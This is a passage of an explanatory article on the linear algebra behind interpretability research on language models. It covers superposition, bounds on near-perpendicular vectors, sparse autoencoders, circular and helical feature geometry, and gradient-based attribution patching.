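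With the original unit vectors and the bias of −0.309, the second row also comes out well, with readings of exactly 1 for both present features and 0 for the others. The network fails completely in the third row, where the readings of f1 and f3 fall below zero after the bias and only f2, which is absent, has a positive reading.

A better decoder wouldn't help with the third row, because f1 + f3 and 0.618 × f2 give exactly the same activation vector. This adds little to the network's average error because such inputs are rare. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features occur together in only about 8% of inputs, and half of all pairs are neighbors. If all five features were present at equal strength, their vectors would cancel and the activation would be zero.

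### Other shapes, and larger networks

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. For unit vectors, this is 1 divided by the sum of the squared dot products of the feature's vector with every feature vector, including itself. Each feature in the pentagon gets 1/(1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 2/5 of a dimension.

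The fractions clustered at a few values, each corresponding to a shape: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposite pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees). A network with more dimensions often combines several shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so that features in different shapes don't interfere. For example, it might place a pentagon in one plane and an opposite pair on a line at right angles to it.

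Features that tend to occur together usually got perpendicular directions, while features that never occur together got opposite ones. This makes sense, since an opposite pair fails only when both features are present.

Superposition can also support computation. In another experiment, a network with 40 hidden neurons had to output the absolute values of 100 features. The exact method, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), needs two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can cover only 20 features. When the features were sparse, the network used each neuron for several features and approximated the absolute values of more than 20.

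Three outside groups replicated parts of this work, so the toy results are solid. How far they apply to language models is less certain. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition would explain why many neurons in real networks respond to several unrelated things, and why such neurons are more common in the later layers of one image model, where features are more specific and therefore rarer. They were much less confident about the shapes, which they thought might be peculiar to their toy model. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that random unembeddings contain similar shapes, so finding one in a real model isn't strong evidence that the model learned it.

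In a larger version of the toy model, the feature vectors behave more like random directions. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) used 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 present at once. In narrow networks, some features had vectors of ordinary length and the rest had vectors close to zero, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the researchers added dimensions, more features got vectors of ordinary length, until every feature had one. Even the narrowest networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

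The width at which every feature gets a vector grows roughly in proportion to k log(n/k), where n is the number of features and k the average number present at once. This width therefore depends much less on the number of features than on how many of them occur together. Above this width, Guo and colleagues could predict the network's error well by treating the directions as random. When some features were more common than others, the more common ones got vectors first.

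### How much room there is

The pentagon is a misleading picture of a residual stream because a plane has only two dimensions. Two random directions in a plane are about as likely to meet at 20 degrees as at 80, but in a space with many dimensions they are almost always close to perpendicular.

To see why, choose coordinates so that one unit vector is the first axis. Its cosine similarity with a random unit vector is then the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each is 1/d on average. The cosine is therefore typically about 1/√d in size, and is as likely to be negative as positive.

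| Dimensions | Typical size of the cosine | Typical distance from 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 100 | 0.10 | 5.7° |
| 768 | 0.036 | 2.1° |
| 12,288 (GPT-3) | 0.009 | 0.5° |

The vectors in a real model needn't be almost orthogonal. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, found that pairs of token embeddings in GPT-2 small have an average cosine similarity of 0.27, whereas random vectors would average 0. A token's embedding is presumably a sum of several features, and two tokens can share some of them, so this result doesn't count against superposition.

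People usually cite the *Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* to explain how many near-perpendicular directions fit in a space. Gupta's course notes *Dimension Reduction and the JL Lemma* prove a version in which any N points, in a space of any dimension, can be mapped to a space with a number of dimensions proportional to (log N)/ε², while the squared distance between each pair changes by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The map multiplies each point by a matrix of random numbers and rescales the result. Applied to N perpendicular unit vectors, it produces N nearly perpendicular vectors. Because N appears only in a logarithm, the number of vectors can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

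Exponential growth can start slowly, though. Luisto applied the lemma directly to 768 dimensions, allowing cosines of up to about 1/3, and it guaranteed only 13 vectors, far fewer than the 768 axes. The lemma is wasteful here because it protects the distances between any points whatever. The blog post *There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product* gives a more direct argument, which extends easily to negative cosines:

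1. Create m random vectors by flipping a coin for each coordinate, which becomes 1/√d or −1/√d. Each vector then has length 1.
2. The dot product of two of them is the average of d random values of 1 or −1. The probability that it is larger than ε or smaller than −ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2).
3. There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair fails is less than m²e^(−dε²/2).
4. If m is no larger than e^(dε²/4), this probability is below 1, so at least one set of coin flips produces no failures.

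For 768 dimensions and a tolerance of 1/3, the formula guarantees 1.8 billion vectors instead of 13. For a tolerance of 0.1, it guarantees only 6, again fewer than the 768 axes, though Luisto expects that between 1,000 and 100,000 are achievable. Whether GPT-2 small has room for billions of directions or only thousands therefore depends on how much interference it can tolerate.

Wider models have room for many more features. *How much superposition is there*, a forum post, estimates that 10 trillion concepts in 8,192 dimensions would interfere less than 100,000 concepts in 768. This is supported by a rule of thumb that the largest overlap between one of N random vectors in d dimensions and any of the others is about √(2 ln N / d), which is 0.09 in the first case and 0.17 in the second.

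### The Welch bound and a mistake in a 3Blue1Brown video

The *Welch bound* sets a limit in the other direction. Among N unit vectors in d dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine whose size is at least

√((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

The proof uses only the Gram matrix and its eigenvalues. For 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, it goes as follows:

1. The Gram matrix has 10,000 rows and columns, with a 1 at each place on the diagonal. Its eigenvalues therefore add up to 10,000.
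2. Its rank is at most 100, so at most 100 eigenvalues are not zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal, at 100 each, which gives 100 × 100² = 1,000,000.
3. For a symmetric matrix, this sum equals the sum of all the squared entries. The diagonal accounts for 10,000, which leaves at least 990,000 for the 99,990,000 other entries.
4. The average squared cosine is thus at least 0.0099, so some cosine has a size of at least √0.0099 = 0.0995.

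An angle with that cosine is about 84.3 degrees, or 95.7 if the cosine is negative. The angles between pairs therefore can't all be between 89 and 91 degrees.

Sanderson made this impossible claim in 3Blue1Brown's August 2024 video on how language models store facts. He generated 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions, ran a program that nudged them toward right angles, and showed a chart in which every angle seemed to lie between 89 and 91 degrees. Sanderson and Sun (2024) correct the mistake in *How might LLMs store facts*, the written version of the lesson. The program's cost function hardly penalized pairs with dot products near 1 or −1, and a few such pairs were hidden at the edges of the chart. They add that so many vectors probably can't be this close to perpendicular in 100 dimensions, though they give the number as 100,000 instead of 10,000.

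The Welch bound makes this certain and shows how large the error was. At least 480,000 of the 50 million pairs must have been outside the range of 89 to 91 degrees. A simple way to build an arrangement like this is to choose 100 perpendicular axes and place 100 vectors on each. About 99% of the pairs are then exactly perpendicular, and the other 1% lie on the same line. The bound also rules out fitting more than 103 vectors in 100 dimensions with every pair between 89 and 91 degrees apart, and the true maximum may be lower.

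Sanderson and Sun still defend the broader claim that the number of near-perpendicular vectors grows exponentially with dimension, and they are right. They cite calculations by a viewer, Nick Yoder, who found that if angles must stay between 89 and 91 degrees, the results become interesting only above 250,000 dimensions. If angles can be as small as 85 degrees, Yoder estimates that GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions can hold well over 40 billion vectors. That estimate is plausible, since the coin-flip formula guarantees about 14 billion.

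The bound also shows that arranging the vectors carefully barely reduces interference on average. Random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, and the best possible arrangement of 10,000 vectors only lowers this to 0.0995. Interference between pairs is almost unavoidable at this scale, so a network has to rely on few features being present at once.

### Why decoding needs sparsity

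Small overlaps between features add up. If k other features are present at strength 1 in random directions in d dimensions, their false contributions to a reading partly cancel, and the total error is typically about √(k/d). In 100 dimensions, a reading that should be 1 is off by about 0.1 when one other feature is present, 0.7 when 50 are, and 10 when 10,000 are.

*Compressed sensing* is the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. The first condition is that the answer must be unique. Gupta's notes show that if any 2s of the direction vectors are linearly independent, no activation has two different descriptions with at most s features each. If it did, subtracting one description from the other would give a combination of at most 2s vectors, with coefficients not all zero, that adds up to zero, so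 those vectors would not be linearly independent.

In the pentagon, any two vectors are independent but no three are, so the test guarantees a unique answer only when one feature is present. This matches the confusion between f1 + f3 and f2. In 768 dimensions, almost any choice of directions passes the test for up to 384 features at once. But finding the description with the fewest features can take an impractical amount of computation, and small errors in the activation can make the answer wrong.

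*Basis pursuit* is a practical alternative. It finds the list of strengths that reproduces the activation exactly with the smallest sum of absolute values. For f1 at strength 0.5 in the pentagon, it returns exactly 0.5, while the network with the longer vectors and the bias of −0.447 returned 0.28. For f1 + f3, it wrongly returns f2 at strength 0.618, because that list has a smaller sum. With suitable directions, basis pursuit recovers any k features out of n when the number of dimensions is at least a constant times k log(n/k).

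A transformer can't run basis pursuit in a single step, because a neuron in the next layer takes one dot product, adds a bias and applies a simple nonlinear function. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) therefore separate two claims that people often treat as one: that an activation is a sum of feature vectors, and that a dot product can read each feature accurately. They prove that the second claim needs many more dimensions, with the number growing roughly with k² instead of k.

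The k² comes from the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. To keep the total error below ε with k features present, each overlap must be below ε/k, and the number of dimensions needed grows as the inverse square of the allowed overlap. Suppose a model has a million features, 10 of them are present at once, and errors of up to 0.5 are acceptable. Each overlap must then be below 0.05, and the coin-flip formula gives about 22,000 dimensions. With 20 features present, it gives about 88,000.

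Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and a nonlinear function to the reading doesn't help much. Their result still allows an exponential number of features, as long as few are present at once. It covers the worst case, while a trained model can tolerate occasional errors, as the pentagon network does. It doesn't require the feature directions themselves to be nearly perpendicular, since a separate reading vector can avoid some of the overlap, as described in the section on projection.

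### Sparse autoencoders

Compressed sensing assumes that the directions are known. In a language model they aren't, so researchers have to learn the directions and the strengths together, from activations alone. A *sparse autoencoder* attempts this in three steps:

1. The encoder multiplies an activation by a matrix, adds a bias and applies ReLU. This gives a long list of numbers called *latents*, most of which should be zero.
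2. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own dictionary vector and adds up the results.
3. Training reduces the difference between this sum and the original activation, along with a penalty on the sum of the latents. In the *TopK* version, the encoder instead keeps a fixed number of the largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

The decoder computes a linear combination, as in Sanderson's Chapter 2, but with an overcomplete set of vectors instead of a basis. The encoder is like one layer of a network, so it has the same limits as the reading step that Garg and colleagues analyzed.

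Researchers have used the method to extract millions of directions from large language models, and people can recognize a clear theme in the texts that activate many of them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to hope that such dictionaries are more than convenient summaries. If activations are sparse sums of vectors from a well-behaved dictionary, then any dictionary with one vector fewer that still describes every activation exactly must use twice as many vectors for at least one of them. In the pentagon, for example, removing f2 from the dictionary would still leave its direction expressible as 1.618 × f1 + 1.618 × f3, but that takes two features instead of one.

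Training for sparsity can also lead to the wrong dictionary. Suppose "animal" has the direction (1, 0) and "dog" has the direction (0, 1). Every text about dogs is also about animals, so its activation is (1, 1). A dictionary with the true directions needs two latents of 1 each to reconstruct this, for a total of 2. If the vector for "dog" is (0.71, 0.71) instead, one latent of 1.41 is enough. The second dictionary reconstructs the activation equally well and has a smaller sparsity penalty, so training moves toward it, even though its "animal" latent is zero for every text about dogs.

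This is called *feature absorption* because the specific latent has absorbed the general one. Chanin and colleagues named the problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They found latents that seemed to detect a word's first letter but failed to respond to some words that start with it. Changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity did not solve the problem. A researcher who uses such a latent to find every text with a certain property will miss some, even if the latent's label correctly describes all the texts that activate it. Absorption may be another reason, besides the bad labels, that sparse autoencoders detected concepts so much worse than linear probes in AxBench.

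### Dictionaries that change with the seed

If a sparse autoencoder found a model's true features, training it again from different random starting weights should give about the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that it often doesn't. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

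The problem also appeared in two other language models, in several layers and with a second dataset. ReLU autoencoders trained with a penalty were more consistent than newer TopK autoencoders, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations, but that researchers should not treat it as a complete list of the features a model uses.

Counting shared features may make the dictionaries look more different than they are, because some latents matter much more than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent is to have a similar counterpart in another training run. The stable latents accounted for most of the dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones individually had little effect and mostly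 responded to rare surface details of the text.

Groups of unstable latents still often covered the same low-dimensional subspace in every run, but each run divided that subspace differently. Suppose part of the activation is equally likely to point in any direction in a plane. One autoencoder might learn the four vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and another might learn the same four rotated by 45 degrees. Both reconstruct the data equally well, although no vector in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any vector in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered the right subspace but not a consistent set of latents within it.

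Before building an explanation on a single latent, a researcher can retrain the autoencoder from another seed. If a similar latent appears, the direction is less likely to be an accident of training, but if only the subspace reappears, there may be no single direction to find.

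## Features that are not single directions

The day of the week is the best-known feature that seems to need a whole plane. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and the larger Mistral 7B represent the seven days in a circle, in calendar order.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looks for multi-dimensional features in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder that has to describe a circle with few active latents tends to learn many vectors around it, so the paper groups dictionary vectors by cosine similarity. It then rebuilds the activations from one group at a time and plots them along their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, three of 1,000 groups gave circles, for weekdays, months and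 the years of the twentieth century. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was present, and the circle's radius grew with that strength, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

### A test for features that can't be split

A plane has two axes, so the circle might just be two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Their examples are latitude and longitude, which are independent, and dog breeds, which each have their own direction and don't occur together.

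The weekday circle fails both conditions. Put Monday at (1, 0) and the other days at equal steps counterclockwise:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.62, 0.78) | (−0.22, 0.97) | (−0.90, 0.43) | (−0.90, −0.43) | (−0.22, −0.97) | (0.62, −0.78) |

The coordinates aren't independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. The points also don't mostly lie on one line, because a line can pass through at most two of them.

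Real activations are noisier, so the researchers used two scores. The first measures how much knowing one coordinate helps predict the other, taking the minimum over all rotations of the axes. The second is the largest share of points that a thin straight band can cover. In a ranking of the 1,000 groups that combined both scores, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. The researchers could not explain why they found so few other interpretable multidimensional features.

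### "Two days later" as a rotation

On this circle, "two days later" is a turn of 2 × 360/7, or about 103 degrees. Its matrix is

[[−0.22, −0.97], [0.97, −0.22]]

Multiplying the matrix R by Tuesday's coordinates gives (−0.90, 0.43) after rounding, which is Thursday. Saturday becomes (1, 0), which is Monday, so the week wraps around. Sanderson teaches this kind of ordinary linear algebra with the quarter turn in Chapter 4. Stretching the plane would turn the circle into an ellipse and R into A⁻¹RA, which would still move every day forward by two.

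A single steering vector can't move every day forward by two. The vector from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97). Adding it to Saturday gives about (−1.44, 0), a point outside the circle, halfway between the directions of Thursday and Friday.

A fixed matrix isn't enough either if the number of days varies. Turning an angle a by an angle b uses the formula cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, which multiplies values that depend on the starting day by values that depend on the number of days. The model needs its nonlinear steps to compute these products.

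Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly, and GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, although it also has the circles.

In the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this had almost the same effect as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. In layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit was on average 2.58 above the original answer's, or 2.01 above when they used the plane from the autoencoder. The plane therefore encodes the starting day, but the experiment doesn't show that the model finds the answer by rotating the circle.

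### Addition with helices

Models represent numbers with a similar structure, but with more circles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models add whole numbers below 100. They described the activation for a number a as a linear combination of a itself and the pairs cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair traces a circle once every T numbers. The term a increases steadily, and combining it with a circle gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. The sines and cosines are *Fourier components*, waves of fixed period that can be added to build other functions.

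A model can add 7 and 8 by adding angles. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Their sum is 540, or 180 after subtracting a full turn. That is the position of 5, so the last digit is 5. On the circle with period 100, 7 and 8 are at 25.2 and 28.8 degrees, and their sum, 54, is the position of 15.

Kantamneni and Tegmark checked the description by patching. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they replaced the activation for a with its fitted helix and measured how far the logit of the right answer rose:

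| Task | Whole activation | Helix | First nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix also has nine terms, so the comparison is fair. It does better on addition and subtraction but worse on the last three tasks, which suggests that numbers have structure the helix doesn't capture. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

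In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by ordinary addition, not by turning a 12-step circle as one might expect. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Before the conversion, the model also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, though both become September.

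The addition relies on 28 neurons in layer 18, which form clusters for periods such as 2, 5 and 10. At the token where the model combines the two inputs, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle of months until layers 22 to 25. The model does represent months in a circle, but it seems to use that circle for input and output, and its number system for the calculation in between.

### Counting characters along a curve

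A linear probe can predict a feature's value accurately even when the feature doesn't lie on a line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to predict line breaks in fixed-width text, even though it receives tokens, not characters. A linear probe after layer 1 predicts the number of characters since the last break with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions.

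The extra dimensions help the model compare numbers. To detect the end of a line, an attention head compares the number of characters so far with the line width. If both were lengths along one direction, the attention score would be proportional to their product, and a count of 40 would match a width of 80 better than a width of 40. If each character instead turns the vector 2 degrees around a circle, the dot product is largest when the count equals the width. If the head's QK matrix first turns one vector by 10 degrees, the score is largest when the count is five short of the width.

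Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work in roughly this way. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between count probes and width probes was at most about 0.25. Applying one such head's query and key matrices brought the similarity close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. Several heads use different offsets, because one head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

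A curve also keeps neighboring counts apart. Suppose a count t had the activation (1, t), so that all counts lay on a line. After normalization, which leaves only a vector's angle, counts of 1 and 2 would be 18 degrees apart, but 149 and 150 would be less than 0.003 degrees apart. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep its points well separated without placing some of them very far from the origin.

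To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, but only within the six-dimensional subspace. This changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the subspace had a large effect on the model's error only when the next token was a line break.

### A ring or seven separate points?

There are enough character counts that a continuous curve describes them naturally. For weekdays, it's less clear that anything lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" on a day moves the activation toward the previous day, and "very late" moves it toward the next. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the days and found that distances along it matched changes in the model's behavior (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation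 and Behavior*, 2026).

In *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested both findings, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. When they steered around the ring near the output, the model's behavior changed smoothly, but when they steered at layer 2, it hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Clock times moved activations around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as far. Neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart.

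They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering up to halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size in a direction outside the ring's plane, computed from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. The model apparently represents the time of day mostly outside that plane.

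This favors seven states over a continuous ring, at least for weekdays. The step-like pattern comes partly from the logits of the weekday names, and days are already discrete. Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested concepts that vary continuously, such as color.

### Position stored as size

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code that, unlike circles and helices, does not assign different values to different places in a subspace. They trained small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens. The smallest networks gave each token one direction and recorded the token's position in the sequence by the magnitude along that direction.

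Suppose the tokens a and b have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the three positions have the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence a, b, b becomes (1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0, 0.01) = (1, 0.11). To recover the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest part, a, and subtracts (1, 0). It then outputs b and subtracts (0, 0.1), which leaves (0, 0.01), the last b. The researchers call this an *onion* representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

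They tested three explanations by trying to change one token in the stored sequence. The figures are the shares of attempts that worked:

| Explanation | 48 coordinates | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighboring positions | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

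Only the onion explanation works for the two smallest network sizes. Its success in large networks doesn't show that they rely on onion codes, because they also have separate subspaces, which the onion edit can imitate. So far, onion codes are a clear counterexample only in small recurrent networks. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn such codes, but they did not test any.

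### What "linear" means in the hypothesis

Researchers disagree about whether these cases refute the linear representation hypothesis, partly because they define it differently. Engels and colleagues interpret it as two claims, that every feature lies along a one-dimensional line and that an activation is a sparse sum of features. They reject only the first. In their revised version, each feature has its own low-dimensional subspace, and different subspaces are nearly perpendicular. They agree that the weekday circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a plane.

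In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a coauthor of the 2022 formulation, concedes that it combined two claims. He now calls a representation linear if features combine by addition and if scaling a feature changes only its intensity. Under this definition, a feature may have several dimensions. Each day on the circle defines a ray from the origin, and a longer vector along that ray means the day is more strongly present. This fits the cone in GPT-2. Olah considers this kind of linearity the important property, because most interpretability methods could adapt to multidimensional features but not to representations that lack it.

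Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, criticizes a stronger claim, that everything a model computes can be explained through single directions with specific functions. Smith counts the circles as evidence against it and warns that a vaguer definition of "feature" could rescue almost any version. The warning is fair. Any seven vectors lie in a subspace of at most seven dimensions, so finding the weekdays in *some* subspace rules out very little. Olah's two conditions do rule things out, and some of the experiments bear on them:

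- **Addition.** In ordinary web text, Gupta and colleagues found that the preceding words mostly shift all seven weekday vectors together, as if the model added the same vector to each. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a failure. Its curves for the mean and the spread of a probability distribution did not combine by simple addition.
- **Scaling.** When a sentence was evenly split between two days, Gupta and colleagues found activations 21% to 27% closer to the center of the ring, still near one day's ray. This fits a weaker intensity. The onion code violates the condition, because multiplying a token's vector by 10 moves it to an earlier position.

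The one-dimensional version is therefore false as a universal rule, and the weaker version holds approximately for weekdays but not in every known case. Single directions are still useful for fixed questions, such as whether a text mentions Monday. Monday has the highest reading along the direction (1, 0), but Tuesday and Sunday still have readings of 0.62 because they are next to Monday on the circle.

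### Fourier components and tangents

Sanderson's series cover neither Fourier components nor manifolds, but they prepare a learner for both. Eigenvectors, from Chapter 14, are enough to produce a small circle. Suppose each season has a similarity of 2 with itself, 1 with its neighbors and 0 with the opposite season. In calendar order, the matrix of similarities is

[[2, 1, 0, 1], [1, 2, 1, 0], [0, 1, 2, 1], [1, 0, 1, 2]]

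Two of the matrix's eigenvectors, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), have eigenvalue 2. Using them as the first and second coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The seasons form a circle because the eigenvectors are a cosine and a sine sampled at four points. Chapter 16 also helps because it treats functions as vectors, but a learner still has to study sines and cosines as a basis for functions.

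*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains the circle of months in a similar way. How often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. The paper proves that this symmetry produces the circle in word embedding models, and its predictions also match large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including one that explains why celestial objects lie on a sphere in language models' representations. A circle can therefore reflect patterns in the training text, whether or not the model uses the circle to calculate.

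A *manifold* is a shape that looks flat up close, such as a circle or the surface of a ball. Its *tangent space* at a point is the flat space that best fits it near that point. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes activations as sums of points from many nearly perpendicular manifolds, only some of which are rays.

Differentiating each coordinate of the point (cos t, sin t) on the unit circle gives the tangent direction (−sin t, cos t). This is (0, 1) at Monday and (−0.97, −0.22) at Wednesday, so the direction that means "slightly later" changes around the circle. Moving 0.1 along Monday's tangent leads to (1, 0.1), which is still very close to the circle, but moving about 0.90, the distance around the circle from Monday to Tuesday, leads to (1, 0.90), well outside it.

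## From the slope of a curve to gradients and Jacobians

The tangent to the weekday circle is a derivative, so it predicts the effect of a small step well and that of a large step badly. The same limitation applies when researchers use derivatives to estimate which parts of a model matter. *Essence of Calculus* teaches most of the ideas involved, but almost entirely for functions of one variable, whereas a single logit in a language model depends on thousands of inputs. In 3Blue1Brown's chapter list, only the description of Chapter 7, on implicit differentiation, mentions functions with several inputs.

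### Several inputs, several outputs

Take the function xy at x = 3 and y = 2, where its value is 6. Raising x to 3.01 while holding y fixed gives 6.02, so the *partial derivative* with respect to x is 2. The partial derivative with respect to y is 3. Together they form the *gradient*, (2, 3), whose dot product with a small nudge approximates the change in the output. For the nudge (0.01, 0.01), the dot product is 0.05 and the true change is 0.0501. The gradient is therefore a reading vector rather than an arrow, and turning it into a steering direction requires an inner product.

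A function that returns several numbers has one gradient per output. Stacking these as rows gives the *Jacobian*, the matrix that best approximates the function near a point. For the function that sends (x, y) to (xy, x + y), the Jacobian at (3, 2) is

[[2, 3], [1, 1]]

The Jacobian extends the last calculus lesson's picture of local stretching to more dimensions, where a function can also rotate and shear space. The Jacobian of a linear map is the map's matrix at every point.

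The chain rule also extends to vectors. If one function doubles small nudges and the next triples them, together they multiply nudges by 6. With vectors, the Jacobians multiply as matrices, in the order explained in Chapter 4 of the linear algebra series.

### Backpropagation by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. It computes z = Wx, applies ReLU to each number in z to get h, and outputs y = v · h, with

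W = [[1, 2], [3, −1], [−2, 1]] and v = (2, −1, 4)

For the input (1, 1), z is (3, 2, −1), h is (3, 2, 0), and y is 6 − 2 + 0 = 4. Backpropagation then works from the output back to the input:

1. The gradient with respect to h is v, or (2, −1, 4).
2. ReLU has slope 1 at positive numbers and slope 0 at negative ones, so the gradient with respect to z is (2, −1, 0).
3. Multiplying this row by W gives 2 × (1, 2) − 1 × (3, −1) + 0 × (−2, 1) = (−1, 5), the gradient with respect to the input.

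A nudge confirms the result. Raising the second input to 1.01 raises y to 4.05.

Matrix products can be grouped in any way, but starting from the output takes much less computation. Multiplying a row of 768 numbers by a 768 by 768 matrix takes about 590,000 multiplications, while multiplying two matrices of that size takes about 453 million. Because the output here is a single number, backpropagation only has to multiply a row by a matrix at each step.

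Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. The derivative for each weight in W is the gradient at its neuron times the input it multiplies, so the weight 2 in the first row has derivative 2 × 1 = 2. Interpretability researchers more often want the gradient with respect to activations, such as (2, −1, 0) in step 2.

### Estimating the effect of a patch

Activation patching, introduced in the section on projection, replaces an activation with its value from another run and measures the effect on the output. The measurement is exact, but every replacement requires a new *forward pass*, a run of the model from input to output. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 1,024-token prompt gives 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

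*Attribution patching* replaces the measurement with a first-order Taylor estimate. If a is the original activation, a′ is its value from the other run, and M is the score of interest, such as the logit gap between two names, the estimated effect is

(a′ − a) · ∇M

where ∇M is the gradient of M at a. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one *backward pass* (a run of backpropagation) supplies every gradient at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, compares the costs for GPT-2 XL on a prompt of 100 tokens. Patching each of its 1,200 heads at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching costs about as much as four, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward one, so it is about 30,000 times faster.

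The small network shows how the estimate can go wrong. A second input, (0, 1), gives z = (2, −1, 1). Patching one number at a time from this run into the first gives:

| Neuron | Change in z | Gradient | Estimated effect on y | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 to −1 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The third neuron has the largest effect, but its estimate is zero because ReLU is flat at −1. Patching h instead of z gives the same true effects, and the estimates become exact because only a linear step remains. Kramár and colleagues measure neurons after the nonlinear function for this reason.

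The choice of score matters in a similar way. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, most patches have linear effects that add up when measured in logits, while probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

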